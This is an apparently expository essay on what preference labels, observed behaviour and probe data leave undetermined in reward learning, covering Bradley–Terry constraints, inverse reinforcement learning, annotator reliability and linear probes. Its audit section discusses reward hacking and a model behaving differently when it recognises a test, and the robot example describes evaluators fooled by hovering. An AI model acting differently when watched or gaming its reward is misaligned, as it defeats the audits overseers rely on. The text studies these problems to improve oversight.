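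To report individual scores, an analyst must still fix the shared constant, usually by setting one item's score to zero or by making all the scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove that the sum constraint minimises the total variance of the scores. Setting a rarely compared item's score to zero makes every other score look uncertain. The choice of constraint affects the standard errors of individual scores, but not the differences between scores or the standard errors of those differences.

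Comparisons between all pairs of trajectories likewise determine the total rewards up to a constant, so they suffice to find the optimal policy, as Skalse and colleagues proved. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that this guarantee can fail when people see only part of what the agent did.

A connected graph does not guarantee a finite fit. If one response wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its score goes to infinity. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite fit exists if and only if the directed graph of wins is strongly connected, meaning one can get from any response to any other by following wins. Equivalently, however one splits the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Wu and colleagues point out that when this condition fails, some group either was never compared with the rest or never won against them.

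More data can eventually supply the missing wins, since every compared item wins at some point under the Bradley–Terry model, but the missing comparisons are a structural problem. Even the wins can take many comparisons to appear. A response that wins 99.75% of the time has a 78% chance of winning 100 comparisons out of 100. If it does, the data support a large difference in scores but put no upper limit on it. A penalty on large scores would give a finite estimate, but the penalty's strength would largely determine its value.

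Preference data for language models can rarely meet Ford's condition. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the items in such data are typically unique prompt-response pairs. If a prompt has two responses and one label, one response has only won and the other has only lost, so neither has a finite score of its own. Reward modelling works only because the scores of different responses depend on the same parameters.

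### Linear rewards and the span condition

The simplest way to share parameters is a linear reward, $r(x,y) = w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the response such as its helpfulness and length. For comparison $i$, let $d_i = \phi(x_i,y_{i+}) - \phi(x_i,y_{i-})$ be the difference in features. The likelihood then depends on the weights only through the products $w^\top d_i$. Adding a vector $v$ to the weights changes nothing exactly when $v^\top d_i = 0$ for every comparison. Some nonzero $v$ with this property exists unless the differences span the whole feature space, so the weights are identifiable if and only if the differences span it. Equivalently, the information matrix

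$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$$

has no zero eigenvalue, where $p_i$ is the chance that the first response wins comparison $i$.

A feature that has the same value for both responses in every pair doesn't affect the comparisons, so they can't determine its weight. The topic of the prompt is one such feature, and so is the language of the response if every response is in the language of its prompt.

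*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) uses two separate pairs of items to show that shared weights can also make items comparable across disconnected parts of a graph. In the earlier comparisons A–B and C–D, if A and B differ only by one unit of helpfulness, and C and D only by one unit of length, the win rates give a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 2 for length. These weights determine how A compares with C, but that comparison relies on the linear formula, not on any label. If A and C answer different prompts, the true reward could include a separate constant for each prompt. The formula would then be wrong, but the preference probabilities within each prompt would stay the same, so no number of comparisons within prompts could reveal the error.

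Failure of the span condition is easy to overlook when two features move together. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred and rejected responses differ by the same amount in helpfulness as in length, perhaps because the more helpful answers were always the more detailed ones. Every difference has the form $(t, t)$, and the reward difference is $t(w_1 + w_2)$. Any weights that sum to 1 therefore give identical probabilities. Now take a new pair in which the first response is one unit more helpful and one unit shorter, a difference of $(1, -1)$:

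| Weights on helpfulness and length | Reward difference on a training pair with difference (1, 1) | Reward difference on the new pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 73% |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 27% |
| (3, −2) | +1 | +5 | 99% |

The weights (1, 0) describe a labeller who cares only about helpfulness, (0, 1) one who cares only about length, and (3, −2) one who cares a great deal about helpfulness and dislikes long answers. As with the probe that had two equal coordinates, held-out pairs from the same source cannot distinguish these weights. A light penalty would select weights close to (0.5, 0.5), which predict an even split on the new pair.

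Labels on a few pairs of a different kind would resolve the ambiguity. If the true weights are (1, 0), about 20 labels on pairs like the new one would give an estimate of their reward difference with a standard error of 0.5. That is precise enough to make the other two rows of the table very unlikely. Experimental design covers how to choose such pairs before paying for labels.

### How far this carries over to neural reward models

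If the developer freezes the language model and trains only the final linear layer, the span condition applies exactly, with the model's internal representation as $\phi$. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 coordinates for the representation in LLaMA 7B, so determining the layer's weights would take at least 4,096 comparisons with linearly independent differences in $\phi$. If the comparisons are noisy, useful estimates would require more.

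Developers more often train the whole network, which has far more parameters than there are comparisons, so the data cannot determine its weights. This matters in practice mainly if reward functions that agree on the compared pairs can still disagree on the pairs where developers will use the scores, since developers rarely need the weights themselves.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of this for any class $\mathcal{H}$ of reward functions, including neural networks. Write $\Delta f$ for the difference that $f$ assigns to a pair of responses. Their connectivity degree is

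$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{average variance of } f-g \text{ within a prompt, on test data}}.$$

A value of $\lambda$ near zero means that two reward functions in the class nearly agree on everything the labellers compared but disagree on the test responses. In the helpfulness example, $f$ with weights (1, 0) and $g$ with weights (0, 1) make the numerator zero. When each item has its own score, $\lambda$ reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so the graph condition and the span condition are special cases of one requirement.

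If $\mathcal{H}$ contained every possible function, no comparison would constrain the score of any response outside the data. A neural reward model's extrapolation comes from its architecture, pretrained features and training procedure, and runs with different random seeds can extrapolate differently. *ResponseRank* draws a similar conclusion from the classical results: comparisons between items are meaningful only if similar training comparisons connect the items or their features. A model trained only on comparisons within a domain, such as poems with poems, has no labels ranking a poem against something from another domain.

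Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They trained linear layers on frozen Llama 3.1 8B representations, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested them all on the same set of general instruction-following comparisons. The two safety datasets had low connectivity to the test set, and training on them gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. Training on SHP, which had much higher connectivity, gave 78% even though its reward margins were smaller. Training on UltraFeedback, which supplied the test prompts, gave 82%. It had less connectivity than SHP but the largest margins.

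This evidence is suggestive but thin. The four datasets differ in many ways besides connectivity, and the two safety datasets had almost the same accuracy even though one had about four times the connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model. In simulations, where the true reward was known, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high. This is expected of a worst-case measure, since the two functions that the data fail to separate may both be far from the truth.

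### Annotators of unknown reliability

So far every labeller has followed the same reward. Datasets usually pool many labellers, and some models estimate how far to trust each of them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give annotator $k$ a trust parameter $\alpha_k$ and assume

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k (R_i - R_j)\big).$$

A positive $\alpha_k$ means that the annotator tends to prefer the better trajectory, zero means random answers, and a negative value means consistently reversed answers. The model can flip reversed answers and learn from them, but this introduces a new ambiguity. Replacing $R$ with $-R$ and every $\alpha_k$ with $-\alpha_k$ leaves each product unchanged, so the model fits the labels equally well if the supposedly reliable annotators are the reversed ones. Unlike the free constant, the sign matters, because an agent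 trained on $-R$ would seek out what it should avoid.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the rewards up to a constant and a multiplier, which may be negative, if the comparisons connect all the trajectories and the annotators label some of the same pairs whose rewards differ. Without this overlap, for example if one annotator compares only A with B and another compares only B with C, the sign of each annotator's trust value could be reversed independently of the other's. Requiring the largest trust value to have size 1 fixes the size of the multiplier but not its sign.

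An assumption about people has to supply the sign. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones, and they build this into training by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero everywhere. The first update is then roughly a majority vote, and later updates reinforce it. They tested this on simulated annotators with 200 random seeds per mixture, counting a run as correct if the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true one:

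| Annotators | Correct runs, starting from zero reward | Correct runs, starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The method finds the majority's orientation every time, including in the bottom row, whether the majority is right or wrong, and the likelihood does not indicate when the majority is wrong. A developer who knows that one annotator is reliable can fix the sign by requiring that annotator's trust to be positive, without assuming anything about the majority. This would be safer on questions where most annotators share a misconception.

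### Several objectives

Labellers may also care about several things, such as speed and safety. Ordinary comparisons then reveal at most a single reward that combines them. Letting labellers say that two options are incomparable might reveal more, since that answer suggests each option is better in some respect.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, analyse a model of this kind with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences across objectives, and the chance of "incomparable" depends on how spread out those differences are. With two objectives, these answers determine each objective's rewards except for which objective is which and the scale of the conflict between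 them.

With three or more objectives, a continuous family of solutions remains, because rotating the objectives about the direction $(1,1,1)$ preserves both the sum and the spread. For example, a half-turn sends the difference $(3, 0, 0)$ to $(-1, 2, 2)$. Both sum to 3, and in both the squared deviations from the mean sum to 6. An option that is better on the first objective and equal on the rest therefore gets each answer with the same probability as one that is worse on the first objective and better on the other two. If the first objective is safety, the labels do not show whether the option is safer.

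For $k$ features, an ordinary linear reward needs at least $k$ distinct feature differences, but identifying even this much of this model takes at least $k(k+1)/2$. That is 55 differences for 10 features and about 8.4 million for 4,096.

The sum of the objectives is identifiable, so a developer who wants to weight them equally can use it safely. To interpret the objectives separately, the developer needs labels that specify which objective each comparison is about. If annotators judge separately which response is safer and which is more helpful, each objective becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry problem with its own free constants. The set of rotations depends on the symmetric form that Drago and colleagues chose, and a model that treated the objectives differently would have different ambiguities.

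A related ambiguity arises when analysts summarise disagreement between judges. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) gives each judge a separate score for every item, and these scores are unique if each judge's scores must sum to zero. If the analyst then breaks the scores down into a few underlying factors, the sign of each factor is still arbitrary, so the analyst needs information from outside the comparisons to decide which end is "strict" and which is "lenient".

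### Attention and default habits

The model in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, in which the log-odds of a choice are $\eta + \beta\Delta$, has a further consequence when many items are involved. Write $\ell_{ij}$ for the observed log-odds that item $i$ beats item $j$. For any list of rewards $v$ and any attention levels $\beta_{ij}$, setting the default leanings to

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

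reproduces the data perfectly. If both attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, the comparisons therefore do not rule out any reward function whatsoever.

Adding assumptions makes more of the reward identifiable. If there are no defaults but attention still varies, the majority in each compared pair favours the better item, but the size of the gap is not identified. If attention is also equal across pairs, comparisons that form a connected graph determine the rewards up to an additive constant and a positive multiplier. Standard reward modelling makes all these assumptions.

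Cycles of comparisons partially test the assumption of equal attention. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so they must sum to zero around any cycle. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and attention varies so that A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The better item wins most comparisons in every pair, but the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back sum to $0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$, so no set of scores fits. A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison gives B about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C zero. It ranks B above A because the labeller paid closer attention when comparing B with C.

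*Attention Limited Reward Learning* applied the test to 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, against an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from the best Bradley–Terry fit. The probability of such a large excess under that fit was 0.008. This is fairly good evidence against a single score per model, although counting ties as half a win for each side raised the probability to 0.06. It is weak evidence about attention, because pooling votes from many prompts and many people could also create cycles.

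A reward can pass the test and still be untrustworthy, because some defaults leave no cycles. If labellers lean towards each item by a fixed amount $b_i$, perhaps because it is long or well formatted, the log-odds are $\beta(R_i - R_j) + b_i - b_j$. The Bradley–Terry model fits these perfectly with scores $\beta R_i + b_i$. The learned reward then includes $b_i$, and comparisons alone cannot separate it from $\beta R_i$.

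Changing how people label can remove some default biases. A bias towards the response shown first reverses when the developer swaps the order, so averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels it. Swapping does not remove a bias towards longer responses, because length does not depend on the order. The developer needs a measurement besides the label, such as response time, to distinguish a close call from a comparison that nobody read carefully. In 31,854 judgements of which of two bars was closer to a target angle, response times gave 0.035 bits of information per trial about the size of the difference, while the choices gave only 0.0001. The experimenters had set the true angles, but nobody has such a reference for the quality of an essay, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on preference labels.

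## Rewards inferred from behaviour: what the behaviour leaves open

Besides using preference labels, an analyst can record what an agent does, such as how an expert drives or which treatments a doctor chooses, and look for a reward function that explains the choices. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. The reward is hard to identify because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the choice looks the same either way.

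Economists call the same problem dynamic discrete choice. In their models, a person picks the action with the best long-run payoff, but part of that payoff is a random shock that the person sees and the economist does not. Computer scientists often assume instead that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under matching assumptions about the shocks and the bonus, the two models assign the same probability to any given record of states and actions, so one cannot tell from such records which model is true.

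Someone who only wants to imitate the agent can ignore this ambiguity. Predicting what the agent would do in changed circumstances is harder because it requires knowing the rewards behind the agent's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model of the old rules cannot predict the effects of a new policy.

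### What each kind of behaviour determines

How much behaviour reveals depends on how the agent turns rewards into choices. Skalse and colleagues work out the answer for three standard models, assuming unlimited observations and an analyst who knows the environment's dynamics, the discount factor and how noisy the choices are:

| Model of the agent | How the agent chooses | What its policy leaves open |
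|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes all the best actions in each state and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes better actions more often, valuing each as if all later choices will be optimal | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Maximum-entropy (softmax) | Takes better actions more often, valuing each by its own later choices and the bonus for randomness | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |

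An optimal agent's behaviour reveals very little about its reward. The second-best action might be worse by 0.01 or by 1,000, and a reward of zero everywhere can't be ruled out, because it makes every policy optimal. If the agent always picks the same one of several equally good actions, its policy doesn't show that the others are also optimal. Noisy agents, like noisy labellers, reveal more because how often they choose an action shows how much better it is than the alternatives.

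The two noisy models can differ in which action is most likely. A maximum-entropy agent values a final choice between two zero-reward options at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ because of the entropy bonus, so it prefers that choice to a single option with a reward of 0.5, while a Boltzmann-rational agent prefers the single option.

Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

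$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the added terms are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

All the potential terms along a path cancel except the starting state's. The returns of all paths from the same state therefore shift by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to choose differently.

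Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for landing in different states after an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. One example is swapping the rewards of two equally likely outcomes, as in the earlier gamble between B and C. A transition that never happens can have any reward, since it does not affect the average.

If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute and only shaping remains. Cao and colleagues describe the whole equivalence class for a maximum-entropy agent with policy $\pi$ and noise level $\lambda$. For any function $v$ that gives each state a value, exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values:

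$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

The behaviour determines the first term but not $v$. The earlier example, with 10 states and 3 actions, has 30 unknown rewards, and the policy provides only 20 numbers, which leaves one reward free per state. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar established essentially the same result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

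If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward of an action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This explanation is strange but valid, and an agent with this reward gains nothing by planning ahead. The same behaviour can therefore come from a far-sighted agent or from a short-sighted one with different rewards.

The log-policy reward is good enough for some purposes. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. This is because it differs from the true reward only by shaping, which shifts every policy's value equally. An analyst can also use it to estimate how the agent would respond to losing an option, for example how a doctor would respond if the hospital withdrew a treatment. But these results generally hold only under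 the dynamics and discount factor that produced the behaviour.

### A worthless loop

A two-state example shows what goes wrong when the dynamics change. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is zero everywhere. In state 1, action *a* keeps the agent in state 1 and action *b* moves it to state 2. In state 2, the agent can return to state 1 or wait.

An agent with a noisy policy and nothing to gain takes each action half the time. Suppose the analyst's method returns a reward function shaped by a potential of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, written as a reward for each state and action:

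| State and action | Original next state | Learned reward | Next state after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, *a* | State 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | State 2 |
| State 1, *b* | State 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | State 1 |
| State 2, return | State 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | State 1 |
| State 2, wait | State 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | State 2 |

Under the original dynamics, staying in state 1 forever earns −1 at every step, for a total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Moving to state 2 and waiting there earns −10 at once and nothing afterwards. Alternating between the two states forever also totals −10. The total for every path from state 1 has shifted by −10, so the learned reward predicts the observed behaviour perfectly, and training an agent on it would do no harm.

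Now swap where *a* and *b* lead. The agent can go from state 1 to state 2 for −1 and return for 9. If $V$ is the learned value of repeating this loop, then

$$V = -1 + 0.9 \times 9 + 0.81\,V, \qquad V = \frac{7.1}{0.19} \approx 37.4.$$

Moving to state 2 and waiting there has a learned value of −1, and staying in state 1 has one of −100. An agent trained on the learned reward would therefore go round the loop forever, although the loop's true value is 0. If the true reward for each return trip were −1, the loop's learned value would still be 32.6, while its true value would be −4.7.

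The learned reward for *a* includes the potential of the state where *a* used to lead. After the swap, the terms no longer cancel. In general, the learned reward of an action is wrong by

$$\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Phi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\Phi(s')]\big),$$

apart from harmless shaping. Here that is +9 for *a* and −9 for *b*. The ambiguity was harmless in training because the potentials in the reward matched the dynamics. In the terms of the earlier test for sufficiency, the data determined the optimal policy in one environment but not in the other.

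Attaching rewards to whole transitions does not solve this problem. The terms would also cancel under the new dynamics if the learned function gave −10 for any move from state 1 to state 2, whichever action caused it. But *a* never led to state 2 in the original environment, so the behaviour does not constrain the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, whatever average rewards we choose for actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function produces them and still fits the old behaviour perfectly.

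Even a small change in the dynamics can cause a large error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1. If the dynamics differ even slightly in a single state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the original behaviour are at distance 1 in the new environment. By the error formula, the error grows with the size of the potential, which the behaviour does not limit. If 1% of the outcomes of *a* change, a potential of 10 causes an error of only 0.09, but a potential of 1,000 causes an error of 9. This is a worst case. A method that favours small rewards would avoid the most extreme potentials, but the behaviour gives no evidence for that preference.

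Changing the discount factor has the same effect, provided the agent's actions affect which state it moves to. With the original dynamics and a discount factor of 0.5, staying in state 1 has a value of −2 under the learned reward and leaving it for good has a value of −10, so the learned reward now favours staying.

Restricting the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. If the analyst knows that the reward depends only on the state, they can rule out the learned function in the example, because it gives *a* and *b* different rewards in state 1. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this restriction to separate the reward from the potential. Kang shows that the separation also requires deterministic dynamics, enough connections between states in the data, and training that reaches its exact optimum. The restriction is false if the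 agent also cares which action it takes, for example because one takes more effort. Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state, a normalisation discussed in a later section.

### Behaviour in several environments

Watching the same agent after the swap would also have exposed the error. Under the learned reward, a maximum-entropy agent would choose *a* more than 99.99% of the time in state 1, but an indifferent agent still chooses it half the time.

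The two environments together determine the reward up to a constant. A potential $\Phi$ remains possible only if some potential $\Psi$ produces the same four reward changes under the new dynamics. Since the actions in state 2 work as before, $\Psi$ must equal $\Phi$. The actions in state 1 now lead to different places, so the two states must also have equal potential. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a maximum-entropy agent's policies determine its reward up to a constant if the analyst sees them under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to two or three experts who share a reward function but differ in dynamics and discount factor.

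An analyst who can choose the environments may need only a few. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm that identifies the reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale, neither of which affects optimal behaviour. To learn a reward on $d$ states to within an error $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments, so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. This assumes the analyst can put the agent in any environment, which is realistic in a simulator but not in a hospital.

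These results mostly assume that the analyst knows how much each agent discounts the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops that assumption and tries combinations of discount factors on a fine grid. In its designed domains, a reward function could reproduce all the experts' policies only at the true discount factors. In a toy domain with only two experts, however, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that fitted perfectly and was unique up to a constant. The reward therefore looked fully identified whichever pair was assumed, and the data could not determine which pair was right. About 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks.

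### Unknown planning and unknown beliefs

All these theorems also assume that the analyst knows how the agent chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that an analyst who uses the Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy model can get the noise level wrong and still rank all policies correctly, but any other mistake about the agent can make the ranking wrong. If the analyst needs only the optimal policy, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often.

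People's mistakes are more systematic than that. Someone who loses at poker every week might want to win but play badly, or might be a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every possible behaviour, because some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Then, whatever policy the analyst adopts on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence gives that policy at least half the worst possible regret.

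Observing behaviour in more environments does not resolve this ambiguity, because reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged in every environment. The model of annotators with unknown reliability has the same ambiguity.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is usually absurd. Three of the simplest are that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed rule, that they are rewarded at each moment for exactly what they do, and that they are punished for it and seek punishment. A short program can construct each of these from a description of the behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify both the person's goals and their biases. The reversed version of the realistic account is almost exactly as simple as the original.

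The simplicity argument is the paper's main result, but it is less rigorous than the rest. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one. Their more basic result does not depend on the language. It shows that an analyst cannot separate goals from mistakes in observed behaviour without an assumption about at least one of them. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree on when somebody has made a mistake. An analyst can build in the same assumptions, but should not present them as findings.

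Mistaken beliefs cause a similar ambiguity when people evaluate an AI system's behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. An analyst who sees only the approval cannot tell whether the evaluators valued grasping or hovering. If the analyst also knows that they believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that they value grasping.

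Lang and Forré represent each course of events by a vector $\lambda$ of the features it really has, and each observation by a vector $\epsilon$ of the features the evaluator believes are present. The same unknown weights apply to both vectors. Feedback depends on the weights only through the believed features, so a change in the weights goes undetected if it alters no evaluation. Such a change matters if it alters the true value of a possible course of events. The ambiguity vanishes if the believed features span the true ones. This is the same span condition as for linear rewards, except that the feedback depends on believed features rather than real ones.

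For example, suppose the robot sometimes scratches the table where the camera cannot see, and the evaluator always assumes there is no scratch. The believed features are then (1, 0) for a grasp and (0, 0) for a miss, and no amount of feedback determines the weight on scratches. Showing the evaluator one visible scratch, (0, 1), would fix this. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the evaluator's beliefs and that the evaluator can put a number on each observation. Lang and Forré relax the need to know the beliefs exactly and suggest using large pretrained models to represent them, but they have not tested the idea.

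### Inferring a language model's objective

Researchers can use the same methods to find out what an AI system has learned to pursue in training. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried this on six small language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They first trained each model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then tried to recover that objective from the model's outputs alone.

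For each prompt, they paired a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model with one from the original model, and treated the trained model's continuation as preferred. They fitted a linear reward to frozen text features under the Bradley–Terry model. Because a continuation's reward did not depend on its prompt, the reward model had no separate free constant for each prompt. And because each continuation counted as a single action, there were no later states through which potential shaping could change the reward.

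Their Bayesian method starts from a broad prior distribution over the reward weights and updates it in five rounds, each with a fifth of the data. This produces a range of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate. For Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two largest models in the study, the range narrowed in every round and accuracy improved. They then used the average inferred reward to train the original model. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic or stopping abruptly. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true classifier did, and the text was fluent.

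The training results are the best evidence that the method recovered something useful, since they test the reward in use. The evidence on uncertainty is weaker. Bou and colleagues take the shrinking volume of the distribution as a sign that non-identifiability is falling, but the volume shrinks whenever the data constrain some directions, even if others remain as uncertain as they were under the prior. Their approximation also treats the weights as independent, which hides the uncertainty that correlated features create. In the earlier probe example with a correlation of 0.98, each weight had a standard error of 0.50, but the approximation would give 0.10.

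They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the inferred reward and a text's distance from the training data, and conclude that the method reliably flags unfamiliar inputs. Much of this correlation follows from using a linear reward, though, because both quantities grow as the text's features become more extreme.

Bou and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple rewards, small models and a classifier in place of human judgement. The audit was also easier than a real one would be, because they had the original model for comparison and knew the training had a single objective.

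Such an audit also assumes that a model behaves the same under audit as it does elsewhere, but a more capable model may recognise the test and behave differently. The audit data then come from a different process than the behaviour the auditor wants to explain. This was unlikely to matter for small models continuing short snippets, but it is a practical concern for larger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misaligned behaviour appeared only when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests.

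The span condition shows why more audit data would not help. Let $e$ be 1 when the model takes its situation for a test and 0 otherwise, and suppose its behaviour reflects the reward

$$r(y) = w^\top\phi(y) + (1 - e)\,u^\top\phi(y).$$

If $e = 1$ throughout the audit, the second term never appears and $u$ could be anything. A model that always avoids toxic text and one that avoids it only when watched would produce the same data, and the Bayesian posterior over $w$ would keep narrowing in both cases. To learn about $u$, the auditor needs behaviour from situations that the model believes are real, such as records of ordinary use, or from tests in which researchers directly suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. Even then, the auditor has to know whether the model believed it was being tested in each case, which may not be clear from its outputs.

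## Probes: what labelled activations leave open

An analyst who fits a probe has a label for each activation and doesn't have to guess how a person or an agent turned rewards into choices. The labels can still leave the probe's weights undetermined, either because there are too few examples for the number of dimensions or because a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly. If the labelled property always occurs with another one, the analyst can't tell from the weights which of the two the probe detects, even when the weights are fully determined.

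### More dimensions than examples

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on activations from the language model OLMo-2 1B to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, with a separate probe for each of six moral categories such as care and fairness. Each probe had 64 training examples, and each activation had 2,048 coordinates.

Let $h_1, \dots, h_{64}$ be the training activations, and let $v$ be a vector with $v^\top h_i = 0$ for all of them. Then

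$$(w + v)^\top h_i = w^\top h_i,$$

so adding $v$ to the weights changes no training score, and therefore neither the loss nor the accuracy. The vectors with this property form the null space of the training activations. Each example removes at most one dimension from it, so here it has at least 2,048 − 64 = 1,984 dimensions.

Two probes can give identical scores on every training example even when their directions are nearly at right angles. Suppose $w$ lies in the span of the training activations, and $v$ is orthogonal to that span and ten times as long as $w$. Then $w$ and $w + v$ give the same training scores, but the cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10.

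Adding $v$ to the probe changes its score on a new activation $h$ by $v^\top h$. Only the part of $h$ outside the span of the training activations contributes to this change. If activations never vary along $v$ on the texts the analyst wants to label, the ambiguity does no harm to the labels, although the probe's direction remains undetermined. If new texts produce activations with a component along $v$, probes that fit the training data equally well can disagree on those texts.

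How much of a new activation falls outside the span depends on the layer. If activations varied equally in all 2,048 dimensions, 64 examples would cover only about 3% of the squared length of a new one. Real variation is often concentrated in far fewer dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while other models need hundreds of components at every depth. In a layer with concentrated variation, 64 examples can cover most of it, but the largest variation may be unrelated to the property. For example, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces certain last-layer coordinates with extreme values to a heuristic of predicting common words. A property such as fairness could depend on much smaller variation that the examples barely cover.

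Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that such a probe's accuracy may be robust while its direction is noisy, and uses resampling to check. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a similar null-space argument about steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Their null space, however, consists of directions that barely affect the model's output.

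### Separable data

If the activations are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples, a linear probe can fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin flips. The analyst only has to solve $w^\top h_i = y_i$ for every example, and *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) gives an explicit formula for the shortest such $w$. Perfect training accuracy on 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions is therefore no evidence that the network represents the property, so the analyst needs to test the probe on held-out examples.

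Unpenalised logistic regression has no finite best fit on separable data. If some $w$ classifies every example correctly, doubling $w$ doubles every score and so reduces every term of the loss. An example with a score of 1 on the correct side contributes 0.31 to the loss, compared with 0.007 at a score of 5 and about 0.00005 at 10. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. The direction of $w$ isn't determined either, because scaling up the weights of any separating hyperplane brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

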